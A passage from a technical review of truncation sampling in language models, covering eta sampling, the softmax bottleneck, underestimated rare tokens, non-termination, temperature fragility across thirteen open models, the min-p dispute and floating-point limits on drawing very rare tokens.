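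In 294 comparisons of long GPT-2 Large texts, people judged the ending more plausible with eta sampling 53% of the time and with top-p 40% of the time. When the researchers gave the model prompts that already repeated a phrase, 26% of continuations kept repeating it with eta sampling, compared with 47% with top-p. These results support a much lower cut-off than top-p often imposes, but they don't show that the tokens below that lower cut-off are noise.

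The formula for η assumes that high-entropy distributions contain less noise. Hewitt and colleagues said this was probably their "most tenuous assumption".

### The threshold proof and the softmax bottleneck

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* doesn't use a smoothing term. It proves that a probability cut-off of 1 − e^(−δ) or higher leaves only possible tokens, where e^δ is the largest factor by which the model underestimates any token's probability.

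How useful this is depends on δ. The paper gives an upper limit on δ that always holds. A true probability can't exceed 1, so e^δ can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest probability the model ever assigns. If that smallest probability is one in a million, this limit gives a safe cut-off of 0.999999, which almost no tokens survive. A low cut-off is certain to be safe only if the model barely underestimates any token, and whether real models meet that condition is a separate question.

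The paper names the *softmax bottleneck* as a likely source of the errors. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. It also has a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In the GPT-2 models studied, the lists had roughly 700 to 1,200 entries, while the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The model therefore can't set all the logits independently, and raising one changes others as well.

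The paper's smallest example has a hidden state of one number and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose numbers are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Multiplying these numbers by a hidden state of 2.55 gives logits of 1.40, 1.81 and 0.74, which correspond to probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. Whatever the hidden state is, the logit of A lies between those of B and C, because 0.55 lies between 0.71 and 0.29. Suppose that in some context people write B 70% of the time, C 30% of the time and A never. The model can't produce this distribution. The closest it can get is the one above, which gives A a probability of 33%.

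A cut-off can't fix this error, because removing A at 33% would also remove C at 17%. The paper therefore proposes a sampler that uses the tokens' lists of numbers. For a given token, it checks whether a well-trained model could have produced the same output if that token's true probability were zero. If not, the token must be possible, and the sampler keeps it. In the example, it keeps B and C and rejects A.

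The two accounts describe different errors. In the smoothing account, every impossible token gets about the same tiny probability, so a very low cut-off removes them all. In the bottleneck account, an impossible token's probability can be large, depending on which other tokens are represented by similar numbers.

Tests on GPT-2 gave the new sampler modest support. When both samplers removed a large part of the distribution, it scored about 2 to 3 points higher than eta sampling at all four model sizes on a 100-point measure of similarity to human text. At milder settings, which sampler scored higher depended on model size. Human judges preferred the new sampler by 48% to 47% in one comparison and by 43% to 38% in another. Its similarity score also rose as it used more of the tokens' numbers, which the paper treats as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors.

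A more direct test suggests the opposite. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) counted which tokens followed about 84,000 contexts in the public training text of Pythia, a family of open models. It then fitted a list of 2,560 numbers for each context (the hidden state) and for each token directly to these counts, without the rest of the network. The result had the same bottleneck as the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, yet it matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model, including the largest, which has 12 billion.

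So the bottleneck allows much more accurate probabilities than these models reach, and most of their error on these contexts must have another cause. But Izzo notes that a real model has to use the same token lists for vastly more contexts. It is unknown whether all of them can be fit this well.

### Real language in the tail

Both accounts explain why the tail contains noise. The argument against setting its probability to zero is that the tail also contains real language, which models already give too little probability.

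Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built a language for which they could compute it. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million English sentences and used its output at a temperature of 0.85 as the language. The sentence "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36.5 million in this language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from the language and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 other sentences with the true probabilities.

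The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. Training on thirty million sentences reduced the error, but the error levelled off well above zero.

LeBrun and colleagues found that the missing probability had gone to heavily corrupted sentences rather than common ones. They made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models' probabilities were about right for sentences with a few changes and too high for those with more.

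This result partly supports truncation, because a model that gives too much probability to scrambled sentences behaves much like a mixture with noise. But the same model gives too little probability to rare, well-formed sentences, and truncation lowers the probability of many of them to zero. The freed probability goes to the remaining tokens, and so mostly to sentences that were already common.

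The shortfall also conflicts with the condition in the threshold proof. Suppose a model underestimates the probability of a 20-token sentence by a factor of ten. It must then underestimate the probability of at least one token by a factor of at least 10^(1/20), or about 1.12. For an error of that size, the lowest cut-off the proof guarantees is about 11%, which would remove both "run" and "drive" from the dog sentence.

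The defenders of truncation don't dispute the loss. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* concedes that any threshold discards some valid tokens. Hewitt and colleagues reply that generating text has a different purpose from scoring it. A model that ranks sentences needs some probability for the bad ones, whereas a program that writes may only want good ones. They express the trade-off as a cost:

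a × (true probability of the removed tokens) + b × (probability left on impossible tokens)

The weights a and b depend on the use. Someone who wants one readable article will set b high and accept the loss of rare sentences, but a matters more for a sample meant to represent how people write. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that truncation could stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare, and they could not say which kinds of text disappear.

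One weakness of the experiment, which LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge, is that a language generated by a GPT-2-type model probably has less structure than English. They expected such a language to be easier to learn, in which case the errors on real English would be larger, but they had no way to check.

### Texts that never end

Removing the end-of-text token affects the whole text, and at most positions this token has a low probability.

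This is harmless under plain sampling. If the end token has a probability of at least 3% at every step, the text will eventually stop. But if one or two other tokens hold 95% of the probability at each step, top-p 0.95 removes the end token every time, just as it removed "drive", and the text can't stop.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that any decoding method that leaves out at least one token at every step can fail to stop. They constructed a network in which the end token always has a positive probability but ranks last. Plain sampling from this network stops with certainty, while top-k, top-p, greedy decoding and beam search run forever.

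The proof shows that such a model can exist. To see how often real models behave this way, Welleck and colleagues trained two older kinds of network on Wikipedia sentences and counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, over ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

| Method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% |
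| Beam search, 2 beams | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Top-k 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did not finish within 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases under greedy decoding. With random sampling, unfinished outputs were rare even at restrictive settings such as top-p 0.2, and they became rarer as the sampler kept more tokens.

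Exempting the end token from truncation is a simple remedy. It reduced non-termination rates with top-k and top-p to between 0.00% and 0.04%, and Welleck and colleagues attributed the remaining cases to the 1,500-token limit, since some texts would have ended later. They also built a model in which the probability of stopping rises with every token. This fixed non-termination in greedy decoding as well, but raised GPT-2's perplexity on human text from 20.92 to 27.25. For ordinary sampling, non-termination is a weak reason to keep the whole tail, because treating the end token differently nearly eliminates the problem.

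### Small probabilities in newer models

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found little sign that much larger models avoid GPT-2's errors in long passages of prose. They tested 19 base models (trained only to predict text) from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the entropy of its plain samples with its average penalty, −ln P, on human text. This is the 2019 perplexity comparison in logarithms, where the gap for GPT-2 Large was ln 22.73 − ln 12.38, or about 0.6 per token.

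The entropy of the newer models' samples was still too high, and it rose as the text grew longer. For Wikipedia passages and stories, a tenfold increase in model size reduced this excess by only about 11% on average, though the reduction was about 26% in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For program code, the reduction was about half.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how many rare items each kind of text contains. In their simplified model, a text derails when the sampler draws a token that occurred only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, the probability of such a draw after m training tokens is proportional to

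m^(1/α − 1).

For the stories, α is 1.114, which gives an exponent of −0.10, so ten times as much data lowers the risk by only a fifth. More data repeats some rare tokens but also introduces new ones. For code, α is 1.5, and the same increase halves the risk. The measured gaps shrink at roughly these rates. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because there were only three datasets and the theory assumes derailment. A flatter distribution among plausible tokens could also make the entropy too high.

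Other recent work suggests that language models may give rare tokens too little probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) attributes this to Adam, the method used to train most language models, and to similar methods. A rare token's logit goes down a little each time the token is absent from a training batch and up a lot each time it appears. With simpler methods, these changes balance when the token's average probability equals its frequency. Adam divides each change by a running average of the size of recent changes. That average is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward step more than the later downward steps, and the token's probability settles too low.

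For a closely related method and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of the model's probability to the true frequency:

κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β) / (q × B)

Here q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β sets how slowly older values fade from the running average. The ratio is 77% at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. In Kar's example, with β = 0.95 and B = 4,096, κ exceeds 1 for any token that appears less than about once in 80,000 tokens.

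Large models use much bigger batches, however. Pythia's held about 2.1 million tokens, so with the same β, κ reaches 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 42 million. The formula may understate the effect at this batch size, because it treats the tokens in a batch as independent, while a rare name tends to occur many times in one document and then not at all for a long time. Kar tested the prediction only on very small models, where the bias at high κ was larger than the formula predicts.

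Kar's result concerns a token's average probability over all contexts, so it is compatible with the claim that the tail is unreliable. A model can give a token too little probability in contexts where it fits and too much in contexts where it doesn't. LeBrun and colleagues found that pattern in whole sentences.

In a fifth of the contexts in Izzo's sample, the Pythia model's probability for any set of next tokens was within 0.56 percentage points of that set's frequency in the training text. In other contexts the difference could be large. The sample deliberately included many short and frequent contexts, so a fifth is not the share in ordinary text.

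The difficult contexts included frequent ones that many different tokens can follow. Eta sampling assumes the least noise in these high-entropy distributions, so the finding counts against that assumption. LeBrun and colleagues, however, found that models learned their artificial languages better when the entropy was higher. The results may differ because LeBrun and colleagues measured whole sentences, while Izzo measured single steps.

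Even a close match by Izzo's measure is weak evidence that a model's very small probabilities are accurate. If the model gives an impossible token a probability of one in 100,000, the measure changes by only about 0.001 percentage points. Counting which tokens follow a context in real text can't settle the matter either, unless the context is extremely common. A token that follows a context once in a million times will usually be missing from ten thousand occurrences of it.

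Ranking sentences is an easier test than assigning exact probabilities, and models do well on it even with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical counterpart. When rare words replaced common ones, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points among sentences with the same number of tokens. On one difficult construction, in which a noun inside a relative clause can mislead the model about the verb, all seven base models improved with rare words. So the models can still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones far out in the tail, even if both probabilities are wrong. A cut-off at a single step, however, can remove a rare word regardless of the sentence it would have completed.

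All these measurements come from base models or from models trained for the experiment, but most people use instruction-tuned models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of the samples, as truncation does, and makes the model worse at predicting human text. Even without truncation, samples from the largest tuned models vary less than human writing, whereas GPT-2's varied more.

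## Cutting off the tail in thirteen open models

People often use instruction-tuned models at temperatures of 1 or below to answer questions that have a right answer. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested whether truncation makes such models more accurate. The experiment produced 232,700 graded answers from thirteen open-weight models.

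### Default temperatures

In July 2026, La Rosa looked up the temperatures that several widely used systems set or recommend. The last column below shows how likely "drive" is in the dog sentence at each temperature, before any truncation.

| Source of the setting | Temperature | Probability of "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 1.4% |
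| OpenAI's chat completions API and Anthropic's messages API | 1.0 | 3% |
| Mistral's model cards (a recommendation) | 0.15 | about one in 7 billion |

llama.cpp's default truncation settings remove "drive" altogether. At Mistral's recommended temperature, truncation would hardly matter for this sentence, because the temperature alone makes "drive" about as rare as any token gets in practice.

La Rosa tested 0.7 and 1.0 to represent the usual range and 1.3 to represent a temperature above it.

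### The experiment

La Rosa used 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and sampled three answers to every question at each random setting. The models had to write out their reasoning in at most 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. Answers that reached the limit are called *capped*. A program looked for a final sentence stating the answer and, if there was none, took the last number or the last letter in parentheses. If it found neither, it marked the answer wrong.

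La Rosa tested all thirteen models with greedy decoding and with plain sampling at the three temperatures. Ten also ran with six truncation settings. Four of these applied top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 or top-nσ 1.0 after the temperature, and the other two applied the same top-p and min-p cutoffs before it. La Rosa ran the whole comparison in llama.cpp with the same prompts and questions because benchmark scores can change with the software that runs the model, even under greedy decoding.

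### Fragile and robust models

Under plain sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. La Rosa calls these models fragile. The other seven, the robust models, lost at most 10 points.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Rise in capped answers, 0.7 to 1.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 75 |
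| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 13 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 38 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6 |
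| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 2 |

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 38, while no other model lost more than 12. Answers to MMLU-Pro were longer, with a median of 398 tokens at T = 0.7 compared with 212 for GSM8K, so the sampler had more chances to draw a damaging token.

La Rosa checked whether the collapse came from llama.cpp or from the compressed weights it used. With the official 16-bit weights and different software, Llama-3.2-3B lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, nearly the same as before. Training after the base model did make a difference, since Hermes-3-8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost only half as much on MMLU-Pro. It is unknown what in Hermes-3-8B's training caused this.

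With 50 questions per task, a change of several points can be noise. La Rosa concludes that all thirteen models except Llama-3.1-8B kept their accuracy at T = 1.0. Yet Hermes-3-8B's accuracy fell by 10.7 points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B's did. In a second run of the same test, Hermes scored 42.7% at both temperatures.

### What the lost answers look like

On MMLU-Pro, the share of incorrect answers that hit the token limit or contained no readable choice rose by 26 to 78 points in the six fragile models, while the share of answers that ended normally with a wrong option stayed the same or fell. These unfinished or unreadable answers are why Llama-3.2-3B could score 3.3% on a test where guessing would give 10%. On GSM8K, the program often took a stray number from incoherent text as the answer, so the same failure could look like a calculation error.

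One answer from Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3 began with a sensible plan for valuing a company's inventory. Partway through, it turned into unrelated words, including "sieve", "Palette" and "sediment", and continued like that until it reached the length limit.

To find out how common this was, La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 answers from four models without telling it which model or temperature had produced each one. All eight capped answers from Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3 were gibberish, while all eight at T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut off by the length limit. Hitting the limit is therefore an imperfect sign of collapse. OLMo-3-7B, which was not in the labelled sample, hit it on 47% of MMLU-Pro questions even at T = 0.7.

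Answers that ended normally at T = 1.3 were sometimes as accurate as greedy ones. Llama-3.1-8B finished only 19 of 150 MMLU-Pro answers with the required sentence, but 78.9% of those were correct, the same as for greedy decoding on those questions. Other models did worse than with greedy decoding: Hermes-3-8B got 47.7% correct, compared with 64.0% for greedy, and Mistral-7B, one of the robust models, got 25.2%, compared with 45.9%. High temperatures can thus also harm an answer without turning it into gibberish, for example through a wrong digit at a critical position.

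The way temperature rescales probabilities may explain why the collapse can be so sudden. In an invented example, the top token has nearly all the probability at every step, but 10,000 tail tokens are each one ten-millionth as probable as the top token at T = 1. Together they have about 0.1% of the probability. Their share falls to about one in a million at T = 0.7 and rises to 4% at T = 1.3. A 400-token answer would contain 0.0004 of them on average at T = 0.7, 0.4 at T = 1 and 16 at T = 1.3. Real tails differ between models and between steps, but the example shows how tail tokens that rarely appear at one temperature can appear many times in an answer at a slightly higher one.

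### Top-nσ and Min-k

Top-nσ works on the logits, like Min-k. It keeps a token v if

u(v) ≥ u_max − n × σ,

where u_max is the highest logit and σ is the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary. In the dog sentence, σ is about 1.44. With n = 1 the cut-off is 8.56, so only "walk" stays. With n = 2 it is 7.11, which also admits "run". Temperature divides the logits and σ by the same number, so the kept set is the same at every temperature.

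At any one step, top-nσ has the same effect as min-p with a base value of e^(−nσ), applied before the temperature, but this base value changes from step to step because σ does. Ding and colleagues object that σ depends mostly on the thousands of tokens irrelevant to the text, and that the results are sensitive to n.

Min-k does not use σ. It sorts the logits and cuts where the drop from one logit to the next, divided by its rank and by the full range R, is largest. R is the same for every rank, so it can't affect where the cut falls. But Ding and colleagues report that the output collapsed at high temperatures when they left R out, which the formula for the cut does not explain.

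Dividing by the rank strongly favours an early cut. If the thirty names are equally probable, as before, and the next token's logit is 12 lower, the value at rank 30 is 12/30 = 0.40, leaving out R, and Min-k keeps all thirty. But if one name is 1.6 times as probable as each of the others, the value at rank 1 is ln 1.6, or 0.47, which is higher than 0.40. Min-k then keeps only that name, raising its probability from about 5% to 100%.

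The fallback for flat distributions keeps at least τ/R tokens, rounded down, with τ = 3 by default. It guarantees two tokens only if R is 1.5 or less, which requires the least probable token in the vocabulary to be at least 22% as probable as the most probable one. That is hardly realistic, so the fallback would not keep the other 29 names.

Ding and colleagues tested Min-k at temperatures from 1 to 10, well above the usual defaults. La Rosa notes that in their GSM8K results, top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another at T = 1, and that the samplers' scores moved further apart only above T = 2. La Rosa's own comparison included top-nσ but not Min-k.

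### Truncation at ordinary and high temperatures

The sampler comparison included six of the robust models but not Gemma-4-E4B, which was used only in the temperature test. Testing four samplers against plain sampling on two tasks, at T = 0.7 and 1.0, gave 96 comparisons. The largest gain was 3.3 points. One of the 96 confidence intervals lay entirely above zero and three lay entirely below it, and chance alone could easily produce that many.

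To estimate how large a real gain could be, La Rosa repeatedly drew 50 questions from the original 50 at random, allowing repeats, and recorded the largest gain each time. It was at most 9.0 points in 95% of these draws. This calculation pooled versions of each model stored at different numerical precisions. With only the most precise of the compressed versions, the limit was 16.0 points. Truncation could therefore still have a modest benefit.

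Greedy decoding cuts off far more of the distribution than any of these samplers, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was within 3 points of plain sampling at T = 0.7 for five of the six robust models. For Mistral-7B, greedy decoding scored 5 points higher.

So leaving the tail in did no measurable harm to these models at ordinary temperatures, though the sampler may still have drawn from it. If the tokens that a truncation rule removes together had only 0.1% of the probability at each step, about a third of 398-token answers would contain at least one of them under plain sampling. La Rosa graded the answers but did not record how probable each drawn token was, so it is unclear whether such draws were common and harmless or too rare to matter.

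By contrast, all four samplers improved accuracy on both tasks when La Rosa ran them on four of the six fragile models at T = 1.3. The table gives the MMLU-Pro results.

| Model | Plain, T = 0.7 | Plain, T = 1.3 | Top-k 40, T = 1.3 | Top-p 0.95, T = 1.3 | Min-p 0.05, T = 1.3 | Top-nσ 1.0, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 7.0% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 42.7% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 38.7% |
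| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42.0% | 26.7% | 37.3% | 36.7% | 42.7% | 40.0% |

(The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are averages over four levels of precision. The others come from new runs, so they differ slightly from the earlier table.)

The best sampler for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. These samplers do little except remove unlikely tokens, so this is good evidence that such tokens caused most of the collapse. But three of the four models were included because they had already failed the temperature test. La Rosa also picked the best samplers after seeing the results, so a sampler chosen in advance would recover less accuracy on average.

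For Llama-3.1-8B, truncation already helped at T = 1.0, where min-p and top-nσ each added about 11 points on MMLU-Pro. The order of truncation and temperature scaling mattered most at T = 1.3. The model scored 16.0% with top-p after temperature scaling and 37.5% with top-p before it, when the temperature had not yet flattened the distribution. Across the seven models in the main test, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and 1.0.

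Even robust models fail at high enough temperatures. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and all three collapsed under plain sampling. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy had barely changed at T = 1.3, but at T = 2.0 it was 84 points lower than at T = 0.7. With top-nσ, none of the three models lost half its accuracy at any temperature up to 2.0.

The thirteen models are small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and they answered in English with thinking mode off. In a check with thinking mode on, which used only 25 questions, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, compared with 2.7 points with it off. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business because La Rosa took the first 50 from a list sorted by subject. A second set from all 14 subjects gave similar losses for the three models that answered it. The study did not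 test open-ended writing, which researchers originally developed truncation for.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves quality and variety in both mathematics and creative writing, and that its benefits aren't limited to high temperatures. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and it had the 18th-highest review score of that year's submissions.

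La Rosa describes the evidence for min-p as coming from temperatures of 1.5 to 3, but the min-p paper also reports gains at ordinary temperatures. On GSM8K, min-p raised Mistral 7B's score from 29.56% with plain sampling to 35.18% at T = 0.7, and from 17.51% to 30.86% at T = 1.0. The gain at T = 1.0 fits La Rosa's pattern, because accuracy with plain sampling was already collapsing there, 12 points below its level at T = 0.7. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in La Rosa's test lost less than 3 points over the same range and gained nothing from min-p at T = 1.0. The gain at T = 0.7 is harder to explain this way, though top-p scored slightly higher than min-p there, at 36.09%.

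Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the min-p paper's evidence and concluded that it does not support the paper's claims. They began with the creative-writing study, in which people scored stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and variety. The min-p paper had compared min-p only with top-p, leaving out the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of the data. At T = 1, with the looser of two truncation settings, quality was 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for top-p. At T = 3 the scores were 7.57, 6.83 and 7.11, in the same order.

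Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings", based on one statistical test that pooled all the scores. These included scores for top-p at 0.1, a setting that makes text very repetitive and scored badly. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the looser setting, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling. Five tests favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level, and one did after correcting for the number of tests.

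The scores are therefore too weak to establish that min-p is better in every setting, but they don't show that the samplers are equal either. Min-p scored higher on average in all 12 comparisons, though most of the differences were small. A more basic problem is that everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so a high score could reflect three good stories rather than a good sampler.

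Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new study with longer stories, different settings and the temperature applied before truncation. They say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same data as further evidence against min-p, because min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it had at other settings.

On GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. To give each sampler the same number of tries, they picked N combinations of temperature and setting at random, noted the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. The blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, 2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three. After Nguyen and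 colleagues pointed out that the prompt format suited only Llama models, a second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p led for two Gemma 2 models.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The best score over many settings shows how accurate a model can be when the user is free to lower the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at fixed temperatures, and in the revised version of their paper they defend this as closer to common practice, since users tend to pick a temperature and keep it. If a user wants T = 1.5, the sampler can matter a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data "weakly suggest" a benefit from min-p at high temperatures, but add that accuracy there is well below accuracy at ordinary temperatures.

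Other objections led to corrections. In another writing test, judged by a language model, the paper had reported the better of two results for min-p (52.01% wins) but the worse of two for top-p (50.07%). The revised version gives 50.43% for top-p. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which came from a text search for "min-p" that produced many false matches. They kept their main conclusions and cited independent tests that they say confirm the results, including one by the developers of top-nσ. They acknowledged some of the changes in a public comment on the conference's review site, but Schaeffer, in a blog post, called the comment misleading and incomplete.

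The dispute continued in April 2026, when Schaeffer (2026) called the withdrawn adoption figures "fabricated" in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*. By his account, conferences had rejected the critique more than once, and at ICML 2026 it was referred for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". He raised similar objections to *p-less sampling*, a newer method with no setting to tune, whose developers had compared it mostly with other samplers at their default settings. In the developers' wider search on GSM8K with Llama 2 7B, the area under the curve of accuracy against temperature was 0.267 for p-less and 0.264 for top-p with p = 0.4.

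## Sampling software and very small probabilities

The calculations so far assume that a program draws every token exactly as often as its probability implies. This is very nearly true for "drive", at 3%. But even under plain sampling, many programs draw tokens with probabilities below about one in ten million too rarely or never, mainly because the random numbers have limited precision.

### Three ways to draw a token

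The cumulative-sum method goes through the vocabulary in a fixed order, keeps a running total of the probabilities, and outputs the first token at which the total exceeds a random number u between 0 and 1.

The *Gumbel-max trick* needs no running total, but it uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary:

1. For each token v, generate a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it into noise: g = −ln(−ln u).
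3. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability: ln P(v) + g.
4. Output the token with the highest sum.

Adding the same constant to every sum doesn't change which one is largest, so a program can use the logits in step 3 and skip the softmax.

The *exponential race* is the same procedure without the outer logarithm. For each token, the program computes a random waiting time E = −ln u and divides it by P(v) to get the token's arrival time. It outputs the token that arrives first. Because ln P(v) + g equals −ln(E/P(v)), this token also has the highest Gumbel sum. The table shows one draw for the dog sentence.

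| Token | P | u | E | Arrival time, E/P | Gumbel sum, ln P + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 0.90 | 0.165 | 1.80 | 2.0 | −0.69 |
| "run" | 0.07 | 0.607 | 0.50 | 7.1 | −1.96 |
| "drive" | 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.03 | 1.0 | −0.02 |

"Drive" wins here because its random number happened to be close to 1.

Each token v wins the race with probability P(v). It arrives at time t with density P(v) × e^(−P(v)t). The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − P(v), so the chance that none of them has arrived by time t is e^(−(1 − P(v))t). Multiplying the two gives P(v) × e^(−t), and integrating over all times from zero to infinity gives P(v).

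Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, note that Llama and Mistral models draw tokens with PyTorch's torch.multinomial function, which uses the Gumbel-max trick. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, describe a single draw with this function as an exponential race.

vLLM also runs the race, but not for every request. If a request uses top-k or top-p and has no seed of its own, vLLM can pass the draw to another library, FlashInfer, on supported NVIDIA hardware. FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, which proposes tokens and discards unsuitable ones, and this saves it from sorting the vocabulary. The two methods give the same probabilities but not the same individual outputs.

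### The floor set by 32-bit random numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^−24 apart, or about 6 in 100 million. Many random number generators use a step of about this size over the whole range from 0 to 1, so u can take roughly 16.8 million values.

With the cumulative-sum method, the program can draw a token only if at least one of these values falls within the token's stretch of the line. About 503,000 of them fall within the stretch for "drive", and one more or one fewer would change its rate by 0.0002%. But suppose 40,000 tail tokens each have a probability of one in 100 million. Each stretch is a sixth as long as the step between values. About one token in six has a value in its stretch and comes up six times as often as it should, while the others never come up. The 40,000 tokens together still get their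 correct share of 0.04%.

They can lose even that share, because the running total has limited precision too. Once the total is above 0.5, adding one hundred-millionth to it in 32-bit arithmetic gives a result that rounds back to the old value. If the 40,000 tokens come last and the program adds them one at a time, the total never changes and all their stretches have zero length. Adding the smallest probabilities first largely avoids this. vLLM's PyTorch code for top-p uses this order, sorting the tokens from least to most probable and removing them while the running total is at most 1 − p.

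The Gumbel-max trick and the exponential race have a different weakness. A very rare token can normally win only with an extremely short waiting time, so its u must be extremely close to 1. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24, which limits the noise g to 16.64. Zheng and colleagues derived the probabilities that result when the noise has a maximum M. For the least probable token in a vocabulary of K tokens, their formula simplifies to

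actual rate / correct rate = exp((K − 1/P) × e^(−M)).

At 32 bits, e^(−M) is 2^−24. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K changes the result by only 0.3%, so the result depends almost entirely on P.

| Correct probability | Actual rate as a share of the correct rate, 32-bit |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 94% |
| One in 10 million | 55% |
| One in 100 million | 0.3% |
| One in a billion | about 10^−26 |

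With 64-bit random numbers, the maximum is 36.74, and the share stays above 99.9999% in every row. The formula treats the noise below the maximum as exact. The random numbers that programs use also have gaps there, so their results will deviate from these figures near the floor.

A 32-bit race is thus a very mild form of truncation, similar to epsilon sampling with a threshold of a few in 100 million, but with a gradual cut-off. With 50,000 tokens, the chance that exact noise would exceed the 32-bit maximum for at least one token is 0.3% per draw, and in all other draws the maximum makes no difference. The tail can therefore lose at most 0.3 percentage points in total, and a token with a probability of 3% can rise to at most 3.009%. Detecting that change by counting would take about 14 million draws. The 0.3-point limit rises in proportion to vocabulary size.

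JAX, a numerical library from Google, states the floor more openly than most libraries. The documentation for its sampling function, which uses the Gumbel-max trick, warns that 32-bit draws in the default mode are biased for events with a probability below about 10^−7. A second mode lowers this limit to about 10^−14 and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. JAX's page on Gumbel noise gives maximum values of about 16 and 32 for the two modes, which agree with these limits because e^(−16) is about 1.1 × 10^−7 and e^(−32) is about 1.3 × 10^−14.

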